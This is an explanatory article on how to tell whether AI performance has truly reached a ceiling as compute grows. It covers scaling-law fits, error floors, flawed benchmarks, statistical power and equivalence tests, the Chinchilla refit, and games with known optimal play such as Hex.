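# Testing for Performance Ceilings as AI Compute Grows

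## What a plateau is and what can cause one

AI systems generally perform better when their developers use more compute, meaning more calculation, to build or run them. The improvement is uneven, and sometimes it appears to stop, as when a developer uses ten times as much compute and the score stays the same. Testing for performance ceilings means finding out why. The plateau may be the best result that any system could reach, or only the best that one training method can reach. A faulty test can also make scores level off, and too few measurements can make a slow rise look flat.

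*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a clear example of a plateau. The institute gave six leading language models 100 tasks from HealthBench, a test in which a model responds to a medical conversation and a grader marks the response against criteria that physicians wrote. Published evaluations typically allow about 16,000 tokens per attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The institute allowed 10 million, 625 times as many, and the average score rose by 0.3 points, give or take 0.4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points, give or take 10.4.

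The six models may have already used whatever medical skill they had, although the median HealthBench score was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The grader was a small language model, and its marks may be too coarse to register better answers. The harness (the software, tools, token limits and prompts through which a model takes a test) may also have contributed. It ended an attempt once a judge model found three submissions in a row equivalent, so a model with 10 million tokens available did not necessarily use them all. McFadyen and colleagues attribute weak scaling to their protocol and do not rule out larger gains under another one.

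### Compute, loss and accuracy

Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), hours of graphics processor time, or tokens. Most compute has traditionally gone to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The usual estimate, also used in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026), is six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Pretraining a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

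Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Inference compute is the compute the trained model uses while it answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by the number of tokens the model generates or reasoning paths it explores, and adds that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks its answers. Performance can level off as one of these uses of compute grows and still rise as another grows. The HealthBench result concerns inference compute, so it doesn't show what more pretraining would do.

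The choice of metric for the vertical axis also matters. Pretraining researchers mostly plot loss, which for a language model is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) splits loss into the randomness of the data itself and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. More compute can shrink the gap but not the randomness.

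Evaluators of finished models prefer to measure accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Accuracy can stay flat while loss falls. For example, if a model assigns the right answer a probability of 30% instead of 1% but still gives a wrong answer a higher one, its loss falls a lot but its accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so every accuracy curve must eventually flatten. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the typical result as an S-curve that looks straight between roughly 20% and 80% accuracy when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

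### A curve that looks flat and is still falling

A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates performance to compute, model size or data. The simplest one with a limit in it is:

error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

"Error" is the loss or the error rate. "Floor" is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. The constant a is the removable error at one unit of compute, and the positive exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same definition with different symbols and treats it as a local empirical model because different experiments produce different slopes.

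How quickly error falls as compute grows depends mainly on the exponent b. A tenfold rise in compute multiplies the removable error by 10^(−b), and halving the removable error takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute, as Zhao and Ren derive. That is about ten times the compute when b = 0.3 and about a million times when b = 0.05. The millionfold figure is realistic. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) takes an exponent of 0.050 from OpenAI's 2020 scaling study and shows on that study's chart that bringing the loss from 6 to 3 took a millionfold increase in compute.

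Two invented curves, both starting at a loss of 6, show how this affects a chart. The first has no floor and b = 0.05. The second has a floor of 2.5, with a = 3.5 and b = 0.14.

| Compute (units) | Loss, no floor | Share of previous loss | Loss, floor of 2.5 | Share of previous loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | – | 6.00 | – |
| 10 | 5.35 | 0.89 | 5.04 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 4.77 | 0.89 | 4.34 | 0.86 |
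| 1,000 | 4.25 | 0.89 | 3.83 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 3.79 | 0.89 | 3.46 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 3.37 | 0.89 | 3.20 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.01 | 0.89 | 3.01 | 0.94 |

The first curve has no floor. Each tenfold rise in compute lowers the loss by 11%, from the beginning of the curve to the end. Yet on a linear axis from 0 to 1,000,000 units, the curve's right half would look flat to almost anyone, because the loss falls only from 3.11 to 3.01. The second curve does have a floor, but it looks much the same on a linear chart. Its floor shows only in the last column, where each tenfold rise removes a smaller share of the loss than the one before.

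A logarithmic compute axis misleads in the other direction. Steady progress that requires exponentially more compute appears as a straight line, which looks healthy. Forethought made this criticism of the charts that OpenAI published for its o1 reasoning model.

### Diminishing returns, plateaus, ceilings and saturation

Writers on AI progress often conflate these terms. Diminishing returns means that each additional unit of compute improves performance less than the last. Every curve of the form above has this property from the start, whether or not it has a floor, so diminishing returns are not evidence for or against a limit.

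A plateau is an observed stretch over which more compute brings no gain larger than a chosen threshold. The threshold has to be stated because it determines whether a result counts as a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain over the last doubling of tokens, convert it to points per tenfold increase, and call anything under one point weak remaining growth. Averaged over the whole extension, scores rose by about 0.1 points per tenfold increase on HealthBench and about 6 on Humanity's Last Exam. A careless threshold can produce a false plateau. If the threshold were a fall of 0.5 per tenfold rise in compute, the curve with no floor in the table would count as having plateaued after 1,000 units.

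A ceiling is the score that a system would approach with unlimited compute if everything else stayed the same. When performance is measured as loss or error, the ceiling is an error floor. Researchers infer a ceiling rather than observe it, and their estimate depends on the equation they choose. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two well-known equations to models trained on program code; one implies a substantial floor and the other a floor close to zero. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, omit the floor for small language models between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and note that the fitted form varies with the range of compute selected. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) includes a floor and interprets it as the randomness of the data. It assumes that the model designs it compares share this floor,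 and states that its finite runs do not identify the value.

Unlike a plateau, which describes one curve, benchmark saturation describes several models' scores on a test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level observed. They call it stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable at a low score. On their index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks have high or very high saturation. That count is uncertain because the index measures only how close the top scores are relative to noise, and the noise estimate depends on the discount chosen for test size. Other discounts moved most benchmarks into a different category, although the ranking changed little. A curve can flatten far below full marks, as on HealthBench, where the median is 0.38.

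### A ceiling depends on what stays fixed

The phrase "while everything else stayed the same" in the definition of a ceiling covers model size, data, the harness and the recipe. The recipe is everything about training that the developer keeps constant while compute grows, such as the algorithm, numerical precision and batch size. Changing any of these may move the ceiling.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with an average mathematics score of 61.69. Another 134 hours of the same training raised the score to 62.02, slightly below a peak it had reached along the way. *BroRL* then returned to the 3,000-step model and trained it with 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. The score rose to 62.62 after 98 hours and 63.03 after 174. The plateau was therefore specific to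 the original training recipe. The gain is small, and the new recipe also used fewer problems per step and a higher learning rate, so the extra attempts may not explain all of it.

Model size can act in the same way. Zhao and Ren plot public results for Pythia, a family of open language models in graded sizes. The small models' performance flattens as they process more text, while the 12-billion-parameter model keeps improving over the same range. Someone who saw only the small models' results would have inferred a ceiling that the family as a whole does not have.

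### Four possible causes

A plateau can come from a limit of the task itself. No predictor can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, however much compute it has. For language, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the error floor with the loss of the best possible predictor that sees the same input. It divides this floor into a part that more context would remove and a subjective part that no context removes. If a medical question omits the patient's age, supplying the age lowers the first part. If competent physicians would disagree about the best answer whatever the context, only asking a different question can lower the second.

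A plateau can reflect *a limit of the recipe or of a fixed resource*, meaning that better performance is possible but something other than compute is in short supply. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes one case mathematically. When a prompt contains too few worked examples, the error levels off above zero as reasoning steps are added, but more examples still reduce it. Whether this counts as a limit of the task depends partly on how the task is defined, since an analyst who regards the prompt as part of the task would call it one.

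*A limit of the test.* A plateau that comes from the measurement is an artefact. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not solve consistently. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of them, often tests that reject correct programs. These roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the set, so a flawless programmer with no inside knowledge might have scored around 84%. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. Faulty tasks may therefore help explain why McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling the token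 budget on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points.

Harness limits count as a problem with the test, because fixing them changes the measurement and not the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on school mathematics problems with a cap on the length of its output. Raising the cap from 256 tokens to 1,024 corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none wrong. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319. The 256-token cap had been cutting answers off, but the cap does not explain the errors that remained above 1,024 tokens.

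Noise can hide a real improvement, making scores look flat. A score s on n right-or-wrong questions has a standard error of about √(s(1−s)/n). With 100 questions and a score of 50%, that is 5 points, enough to hide a real rise of 3 points. With 10,000 questions, it is half a point. Liu and colleagues compared two recipes whose scores differed by even less, 0.33 points across more than 10,000 results. They detected the difference by comparing the recipes problem by problem, which removes the variation that comes from some problems being harder than others. Their statistic does not account for random variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the runs.

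Each cause makes a different prediction about what happens when a researcher changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Cause | Change the task | Change the recipe or add the scarce resource | Change the test | Enlarge the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the task | The plateau moves when the task supplies missing information or has a more definite answer | No effect | No effect, if the new test covers the same task | The curve stays flat, with narrower error bars |
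| Limit of the recipe or of a fixed resource | Plateaus may appear on other tasks, at other heights | The curve rises again | No effect | The curve stays flat |
| Limit of the test | The plateau persists wherever the same scoring or harness applies | Little effect, unless training teaches the test's quirks | The curve rises again | The curve stays flat, since more items of the same kind carry the same fault |
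| Noise | Flat stretches come and go without a pattern | Apparent gains fail to repeat | Apparent gains fail to repeat | A slope emerges |

If a new recipe lifts the curve on an unchanged test, the old plateau was not a limit of the task. If the new recipe fails, another might still work. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that across 19 models, accuracy rises with inference compute and then levels off, sooner on easy tests than on hard ones. Its results cannot establish its claim that the remaining failures come from a fundamental limit on what the models can deduce, because it used a single pass per question and did not change the recipe or the scoring.

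A plateau can also have more than one cause, as the one on HealthBench probably does. Newer models reached the study's threshold score on somewhat more tasks than older ones under the same grader and harness, so the task itself was not what limited the older models, at least. Noise is unlikely to explain the missing gain, because each curve tracks the best score so far within the same attempts, and a large late improvement would have been hard to miss. The models' own limits, the grader and the early stopping rule all remain possible causes.

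The cause of a plateau determines what forecasters can conclude from it. They extrapolate by using a fitted curve to predict performance at more compute than any data point in the fit. The two invented curves above agree at a million units, but at a billion the curve without a floor gives a loss of 2.13 and the curve with one gives 2.69. A limit of the task would justify forecasting no further gain at any amount of compute, while a limit of the recipe justifies that forecast only until somebody changes the recipe. The 2024 claims that AI had hit a "wall" depended heavily on which of these limits people meant. If the plateau is an artefact, a forecast of the test score can be right while the ability behind it keeps growing. OpenAI uses evaluations of this kind when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, and a developer that mistakes an artefact for a ceiling will underestimate the next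 model.

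## How to estimate a ceiling from a scaling curve

To estimate a ceiling, a researcher measures performance at several amounts of compute, fits an equation to the measurements, and finds the value that the equation approaches as compute grows without limit. The measurements cover only the low-compute end of the curve, so the choice of equation can determine the estimate before the researcher fits it to the data.

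### What each equation assumes about the far end

The pure power law, error = a × compute^(−b), has no floor. With both axes logarithmic, it is a straight line that keeps falling, so fitting it assumes that enough compute removes all error. Adding a floor gives the equation from the previous section, whose curve levels off. That equation includes the pure power law as the case where the floor is zero, but fitting it can produce a false floor. Noise bends a straight line upward about as often as downward, so a researcher who allows only floors of zero or more will find a positive floor roughly half the time when none exists.

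Accuracy often follows an S-curve, and a common equation for it is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, the form that the ScaleRL experiments on reinforcement learning use:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / compute)^k)

M is the compute at which the score has covered half the distance from start to ceiling, and k sets the steepness. This equation always has a ceiling. Well above M, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as compute^(−k), like a power law with a floor. Well below M, the gain over the starting score is roughly (ceiling − start) × (compute / M)^k. Doubling (ceiling − start) and multiplying M by 2^(1/k) leaves that product unchanged, so measurements that stop well below M contain almost no information about the ceiling, however precise they are.

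Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, discuss a more general equation, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2022:

(error − floor) / (start − error)^α = a × compute^(−b)

Here "start" is the error before any improvement, for example from random guessing. The formula is the power law with a floor when α = 0 and the sigmoid when α = 1. Any positive α lets the curve stay near its starting error for a while before it falls. Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch could then mean either that the system has nearly reached its floor or that it has not begun to improve.

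### Broken neural scaling laws

All these equations describe error that only ever falls. Some real curves rise for a while and then fall again, a pattern called double descent, and others drop in several stages. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation that joins several power laws smoothly end to end:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ [1 + (x / dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ × fᵢ)

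The performance measure is y, for example an error rate, and x is whatever the researcher scales up. The constant a is the floor, the limit that y approaches. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the steepness of its first segment on logarithmic axes. The symbol ∏ multiplies together one bracket for each break, a place where the steepness changes. Break i is near x = dᵢ. Its bracket is close to 1 when x is far below dᵢ and close to (x / dᵢ)^(−cᵢ) when x is far above it, so passing the break adds cᵢ to the steepness. A smaller fᵢ makes the change more abrupt. With no breaks, the equation is the power law with a floor.

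This equation can describe a plateau in the middle of a curve. If c₁ = −c₀, the second segment is flat, and a second break with a positive c₂ starts a new decline. Each break adds three constants, so a curve with three breaks has twelve in all. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments the equation can fit any smooth curve. A close fit therefore proves little, and they judged the equation by its predictions at values of x larger than those in the fitted data.

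They compared the broken law with four older equations on a public collection of scaling curves. It extrapolated most accurately on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the runners-up came first on 14% and 10%. But when Lee and colleagues fitted the same five equations to 192 curves from language-model training, the broken law had the largest average error, roughly 10%, against 4% for the equation with α. It did best on double descent, for which it has the right shape. The extra constants seem to reduce error when a curve has breaks and increase it otherwise.

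No equation of this kind can predict a break that does not yet show in the data. Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this by training small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size. Error began to fall steeply at about 415 training examples, but their fit predicted the rest of the curve only when it included runs with at least 720 examples. When they repeated the test on noiseless simulated data, the fit still required points from 415 examples upward.

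The equation shows why. For example, a hypothetical break at d = 100 might add 0.3 to the steepness. If the break is gradual (f = 1), the error at x = 50 is already 11% below the line extrapolated from earlier points. If it is abrupt (f = 0.1), the difference at x = 50 is 0.003%, which no realistic experiment could detect. In the abrupt case, a researcher who stops at x = 50 would have no warning of a change that halves the removable error by x = 1,000.

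### Two curves that a small test cannot separate

Even if a curve has no breaks, a short range of compute may not be enough to determine its floor. Two invented curves illustrate this, where c is compute in multiples of the starting budget. Error on the first is 0.5c^(−0.2), which has no floor. Error on the second is 0.10 + 0.40c^(−0.3), which never falls below 10%.

| Compute (c) | Error, no floor | Error, floor of 0.10 | Difference (points) | Standard error of a 500-question test (points) |
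|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.315 | 0.300 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.150 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.079 | 0.125 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

A team that measures at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute with a 500-question test cannot tell a curve with an error floor from one without, because the two never differ by more than one standard error at those points. At 10,000 units, the error is 7.9% on the curve without a floor and 12.5% on the curve with one. The curve without a floor reaches 12.5% at about 1,000 units, a tenth of the compute.

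Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data could in principle pin it down. Here the floor is identifiable but only barely, as a short calculation shows. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the errors at three budgets spaced by equal factors, the power law with a floor passes through all three when

floor = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂)

With errors of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the estimated floor is 0.10. Lowering the middle measurement by two points, to 0.28, raises the estimate to 0.15. Raising it by two points, to 0.32, gives a floor of −0.04, which is impossible for an error rate. Two points is about one standard error, so chance variation in the questions could produce any of these estimates. The equation also has three constants, so three measurements leave no data to check it against.

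### The Chinchilla law and its refit

The best-known estimate of a floor has had a similar problem. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the loss due to the model's limited size, the term with D is the loss due to limited data, and E is the floor. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on the strength of its results.

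Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the same equation to 240 of them. Their fit raised the estimated floor from 1.6934 to 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03, and the exponent β from 0.285 to 0.366. The estimates differed mainly because the original team had averaged the misfit over all runs instead of adding it up, which made it so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. The original team also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

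The same early stop also made the original uncertainty range too narrow. The optimiser barely moved from its starting point on each resampled dataset, so the estimates hardly varied. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. This criticism concerns the exponents. For the floor, Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 from their refit but list no original one to compare it with.

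The new standard error also understates the uncertainty, because it reflects variation among runs like those in the dataset but not the choice of which runs to include. Besiroglu and colleagues had left out five runs that used very little data for their model size. Including them raises the estimated floor to 1.89, an increase of more than two standard errors.

The original and refitted constants behave much like the invented curves. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 2.531 and the refitted ones 2.530. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give 1.92 and 1.97, and their floors are 0.12 apart. The 2022 study's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data has held up better than its estimate of the floor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal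 Scaling* (2025) tested the analysis under various perturbations and confirmed that advice.

The problem remains even with a better optimiser. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published series of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each series, they ran the standard fitting procedure and then searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves.

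Part of that spread reflects poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's misfit exceeded the smallest possible misfit by between 2% and 180%. To measure the rest, Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a program that divides the range of possible constants into boxes. After a change of variables, raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss at the data points, so the predictions at a box's two extreme corners enclose those of every curve inside it. The program discards a box if its best possible fit is worse than one already found, and otherwise splits it and repeats. On an invented dataset, two curves whose misfit was provably within 1% of the minimum still disagreed by a factor of 75 in compute. The method is too slow to give such guarantees at a tight tolerance for the five constants of the Chinchilla law, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from an ordinary search, and the true ranges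 are at least that wide. These ranges have no probabilities attached, and a curve at the edge of one fits the data well but may be implausible on other grounds.

### Ways to narrow the estimate

The most direct check is to fit the equation to low-compute runs and score it on held-out high-compute runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla law this way, using the fitting method that favoured the law most and held-out runs with up to 1,024 times more compute. The average misfit was 11 to 12 times larger on the held-out runs than on the fitted runs, which converts to a rise in the typical error in the loss from about 1% to between 9% and 10%.

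*Skaling* (2026) found a milder deterioration on another dataset. The Chinchilla law explained 99.5% of the variance in the fitted data, but its error in the most distant test region was about three times its error between the fitted points. With an L-shaped selection of runs, the ratio was about four, and a rival equation that couples the effects of size and data had less than a sixth of the Chinchilla law's error in that region. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a law will extrapolate well. A held-out test is also evidence only for the range it covers, so a law that passes at ten times the compute may fail at a thousand times.

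Checking with *information criteria* takes less compute, because it needs no extra runs. These criteria score an equation on how well it fits, with a penalty for each constant. Under the Akaike criterion, adding a floor is worthwhile only if it raises the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted equation) by more than 1. Under the Bayesian criterion, the threshold is half the logarithm of the number of data points, or 2.7 for 240 runs. Even if the three measurements in the invented example lay exactly on the curve with a floor, the floor would raise the log-likelihood by at most 0.3, which is too little under either criterion. A better score for the equation without a floor may therefore mean only that there are too few data points.

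An interval for the floor is more informative than a conclusion about whether a floor exists. To construct a profile interval, the analyst fixes the floor at one value, refits the other constants, records the log-likelihood, and repeats this for other values. The 95% interval usually contains every floor whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best. In the invented example, it would include zero. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same procedure to find its best estimate, trying 400 floors between −0.5 and 1.0. Once the floor is fixed, the rest of the equation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is easy to fit exactly.

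Bootstrapping can also give an interval. The analyst creates many artificial datasets from the real one, refits the equation to each, and measures how much the floor varies. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 4,000 random samples of their 240 runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) keeps every compute level and randomly flips the signs of the differences between data and curve, which suits datasets with few levels. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* resamples only six dataset sizes, with three training runs at each. A random draw of six from six contains four different sizes on average, barely enough to fit an equation with three constants. Every bootstrap also assumes that the equation is correct. If the true curve has a break beyond the data, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true floor.

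Repeating training runs reduces a different uncertainty, the variation in scores between runs that use the same settings but different random seeds. Averaging four runs halves this noise, but testing one model on more questions does not reduce it. In the datasets that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied, each point came from a single run, and standard fits ignore this noise. Large runs are so expensive that they are unlikely to be repeated, but repeating small runs is affordable and at least shows how large the noise is at that scale.

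### Bayesian extrapolation

A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a statement of which curves are plausible, and weighs each curve by how well it matches the data. This gives a range of forecasts instead of a single line. Lee and colleagues used a neural network to do this. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some smooth, some with up to three breaks and some with a rising stretch, and trained the network to predict the later part of each curve from the earlier part. Given a real curve, the network produces a forecast with a range in a single step, without anyone having to choose an equation or a number of breaks.

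On the 192 language-model curves, its average error was 2.7%, compared with 4.1% for the best conventionally fitted equation. Its stated confidence was also more accurate than that of conventional Bayesian fits, but still poor. It scored 0.06 on the paper's own measure, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points between the stated confidence and how often the true value fell within the range.

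The prior matters most where the data are weakest. When Lee and colleagues trained the network on artificial curves from only one family of equations, its error on the language-model curves was 3.5% with one family and 7.5% with another. Artificial curves that were falling when the visible part ended never contained a later break, because the team considered such breaks too hard to predict and found that allowing for them made the forecasts too vague. The network's ranges therefore leave out the possibility that a decline will suddenly speed up or stop, which affects any estimate of a ceiling.

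In another Bayesian approach, Schram and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of whole curves, to predict the training curves of models that haven't been trained. They then fit a scaling law to many random draws of those predictions, which gives a range of estimates for each constant in the law. Their law has no floor, so these ranges don't include uncertainty about a floor.

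### From "no significant gain" to "no gain"

Many claims of a plateau come from comparing two scores rather than fitting a curve. A team doubles the compute, finds no statistically significant gain, and concludes that performance has levelled off. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a significance test only measures how surprising the data would be if the true gain were zero, and a small test rarely produces surprising data even when there is a real gain.

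Suppose more compute raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 72%. If the model answers 500 questions (the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified) at each level of compute, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.9 points. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then miss the gain about 83% of the time.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the smallest gain that would justify the cost, for example two points. The null hypothesis is that the true gain is at least that large. If the observed gain plus 1.645 standard errors is below two points, the researcher can reject a gain of two points or more at the 5% level. The full procedure adds a second test to rule out a loss of the same size, but a claim that performance has stopped rising needs only the first. The researcher must set the threshold before seeing the data, since almost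 any result can pass with a threshold chosen afterwards.

The UK AI Security Institute's HealthBench result, a gain of 0.3 ± 0.4 points, does well by this standard. The upper limit is just under 1 point if 0.4 is the standard error, and about 0.6 if it is the half-width of a 95% interval. Either way, the data rule out an average gain of one point under that protocol.

The number of questions needed for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, is approximately

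n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / gain²

for each level of compute, where p is the accuracy. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% test and 0.842 from the 80% power. With p = 0.70 and a gain of 0.02, this is 6.18 × 0.42 / 0.0004, or about 6,500 questions. An equivalence test with a two-point threshold needs the same number if the true gain is zero. If the true gain is one point, only one point separates it from the threshold, and the requirement quadruples to about 26,000. Few benchmarks are that large.

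Asking the same questions at both levels of compute, as Liu and colleagues did with their two training recipes, can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. Only questions whose result changes add noise, so the share of such questions approximately replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. If 6% of answers go from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, the gain is still two points, but the share is 10% and about 1,500 questions are enough. If 11% improve and 9% get worse, the share is 20% and about 3,100 questions are needed. The saving disappears when the two sets of answers are unrelated. The same pairing works for agents that attempt each task under two token budgets.

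These figures apply to independent questions. Ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages, so a benchmark that groups questions by passage needs more questions than the formula gives.

Passing an equivalence test shows that performance has plateaued, not that it has reached a ceiling. With enough questions, even the invented curve with no floor would pass at a two-point threshold when compute doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 units.

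## Experiments on tasks whose best possible score is known

An estimated performance ceiling is hard to check when nobody knows the true one. For a few kinds of task, researchers can find the best possible score through mathematics or exhaustive calculation. They can then train systems on these tasks and see whether performance levels off at that score or below it.

### How to derive a limit

If a source emits symbols at random with known probabilities, no predictor can have a lower average loss than the source's entropy, which is the average of −log(p) under the true probabilities. With natural logarithms, the entropy of a fair coin is 0.693 and that of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.325.

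For classification, the corresponding limit is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve from the information in the input. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions and a random process has flipped 10% of the recorded answers. A model that knows every true answer will match the recorded one 90% of the time on average. Nothing in a question reveals whether the process flipped its answer, so no strategy can do better. A model that gives the true answer to a share q of the questions has an expected score of

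0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

The flips therefore also shrink gains below the ceiling. Raising q from 90% to 95% raises the score only from 82% to 86%. The limit applies only to the expected score. On 1,000 questions, a perfect model's score has a standard error of just under 1 point, so a score of 91% would be unremarkable, but 95% would suggest that the model had seen the recorded answers. If the flips affect only the training data, the limit disappears, because a model can learn the majority answer to each kind of question, which is the correct answer on a clean test.

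In the same example, the lowest possible loss is 0.325, but a model can reach the accuracy ceiling long before its loss falls that low. A model that always favours the true answer but assigns it a probability of only 60% scores the maximum 90% accuracy, with a loss of 0.551.

In games without chance or hidden information, the limit is instead the best result that each side can force. A program called a solver can find this result by searching the possible continuations of a position. No player can do better than this against a perfect opponent. If two perfect players take turns going first, each gets half the points on average.

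### Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used perfect play as the reference point for a scaling experiment with AlphaZero on the board game Hex. AlphaZero trains a neural network entirely through games against itself, using a tree search to look ahead before each move. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Enlarging the board makes the game harder without changing its rules.

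Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different amounts of compute. Snapshots for the same board then played each other, 1,024 games per pair, and the results gave each snapshot an Elo rating. Elo is the rating system of chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

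A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should win about 91% of their games. Only rating differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones set it at the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so every rating measures the distance from perfect play. The best agents matched MoHex over 128 games, enough to estimate a win rate to within about 7 percentage points.

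Each training run rose along an S-curve to its own plateau. The best ratings at each amount of compute form what Jones calls the compute frontier, which had the same shape on every board. It started flat at the level of random play, climbed by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, and flattened again at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Based on the fitted constants, perfect play takes roughly 10^11 FLOP on a 3×3 board and 10^16 on a 9×9 board.

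When Jones fitted the equation only to boards up to a certain size, it predicted the frontiers on larger boards well, and the error shrank exponentially as the fit included more of the small boards. The equation cuts the rising line off at zero, the rating Jones had already assigned to perfect play, so it predicted how much compute a system needs to reach the ceiling but not the ceiling's height.

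The Hex data also do not show whether progress slows before it reaches the ceiling. Jones found that a sigmoid, which slows down first, fitted as well as the cut-off line, which continues at the full rate until it stops.

A trained network that had plateaued could still play better with more inference compute. On the 9×9 board, a larger tree search during play substantially raised the ratings of finished snapshots. Ten times more training compute had about the same effect as 15 times more search.

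### Connect Four and Pentago

A later study of two other games found little sign of a slowdown before the ceiling. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents to play Connect Four, where players drop tokens into a vertical grid to line up four, and Pentago, where they try to line up five and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They used networks with hidden layers of 4 to 256 neurons, repeated each training run with six random seeds, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

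In both games, the best Elo rating rose by about 220 points with each tenfold increase in compute until it leveled off at optimal play. Ratings also rose by about 350 points with each tenfold increase in network size.

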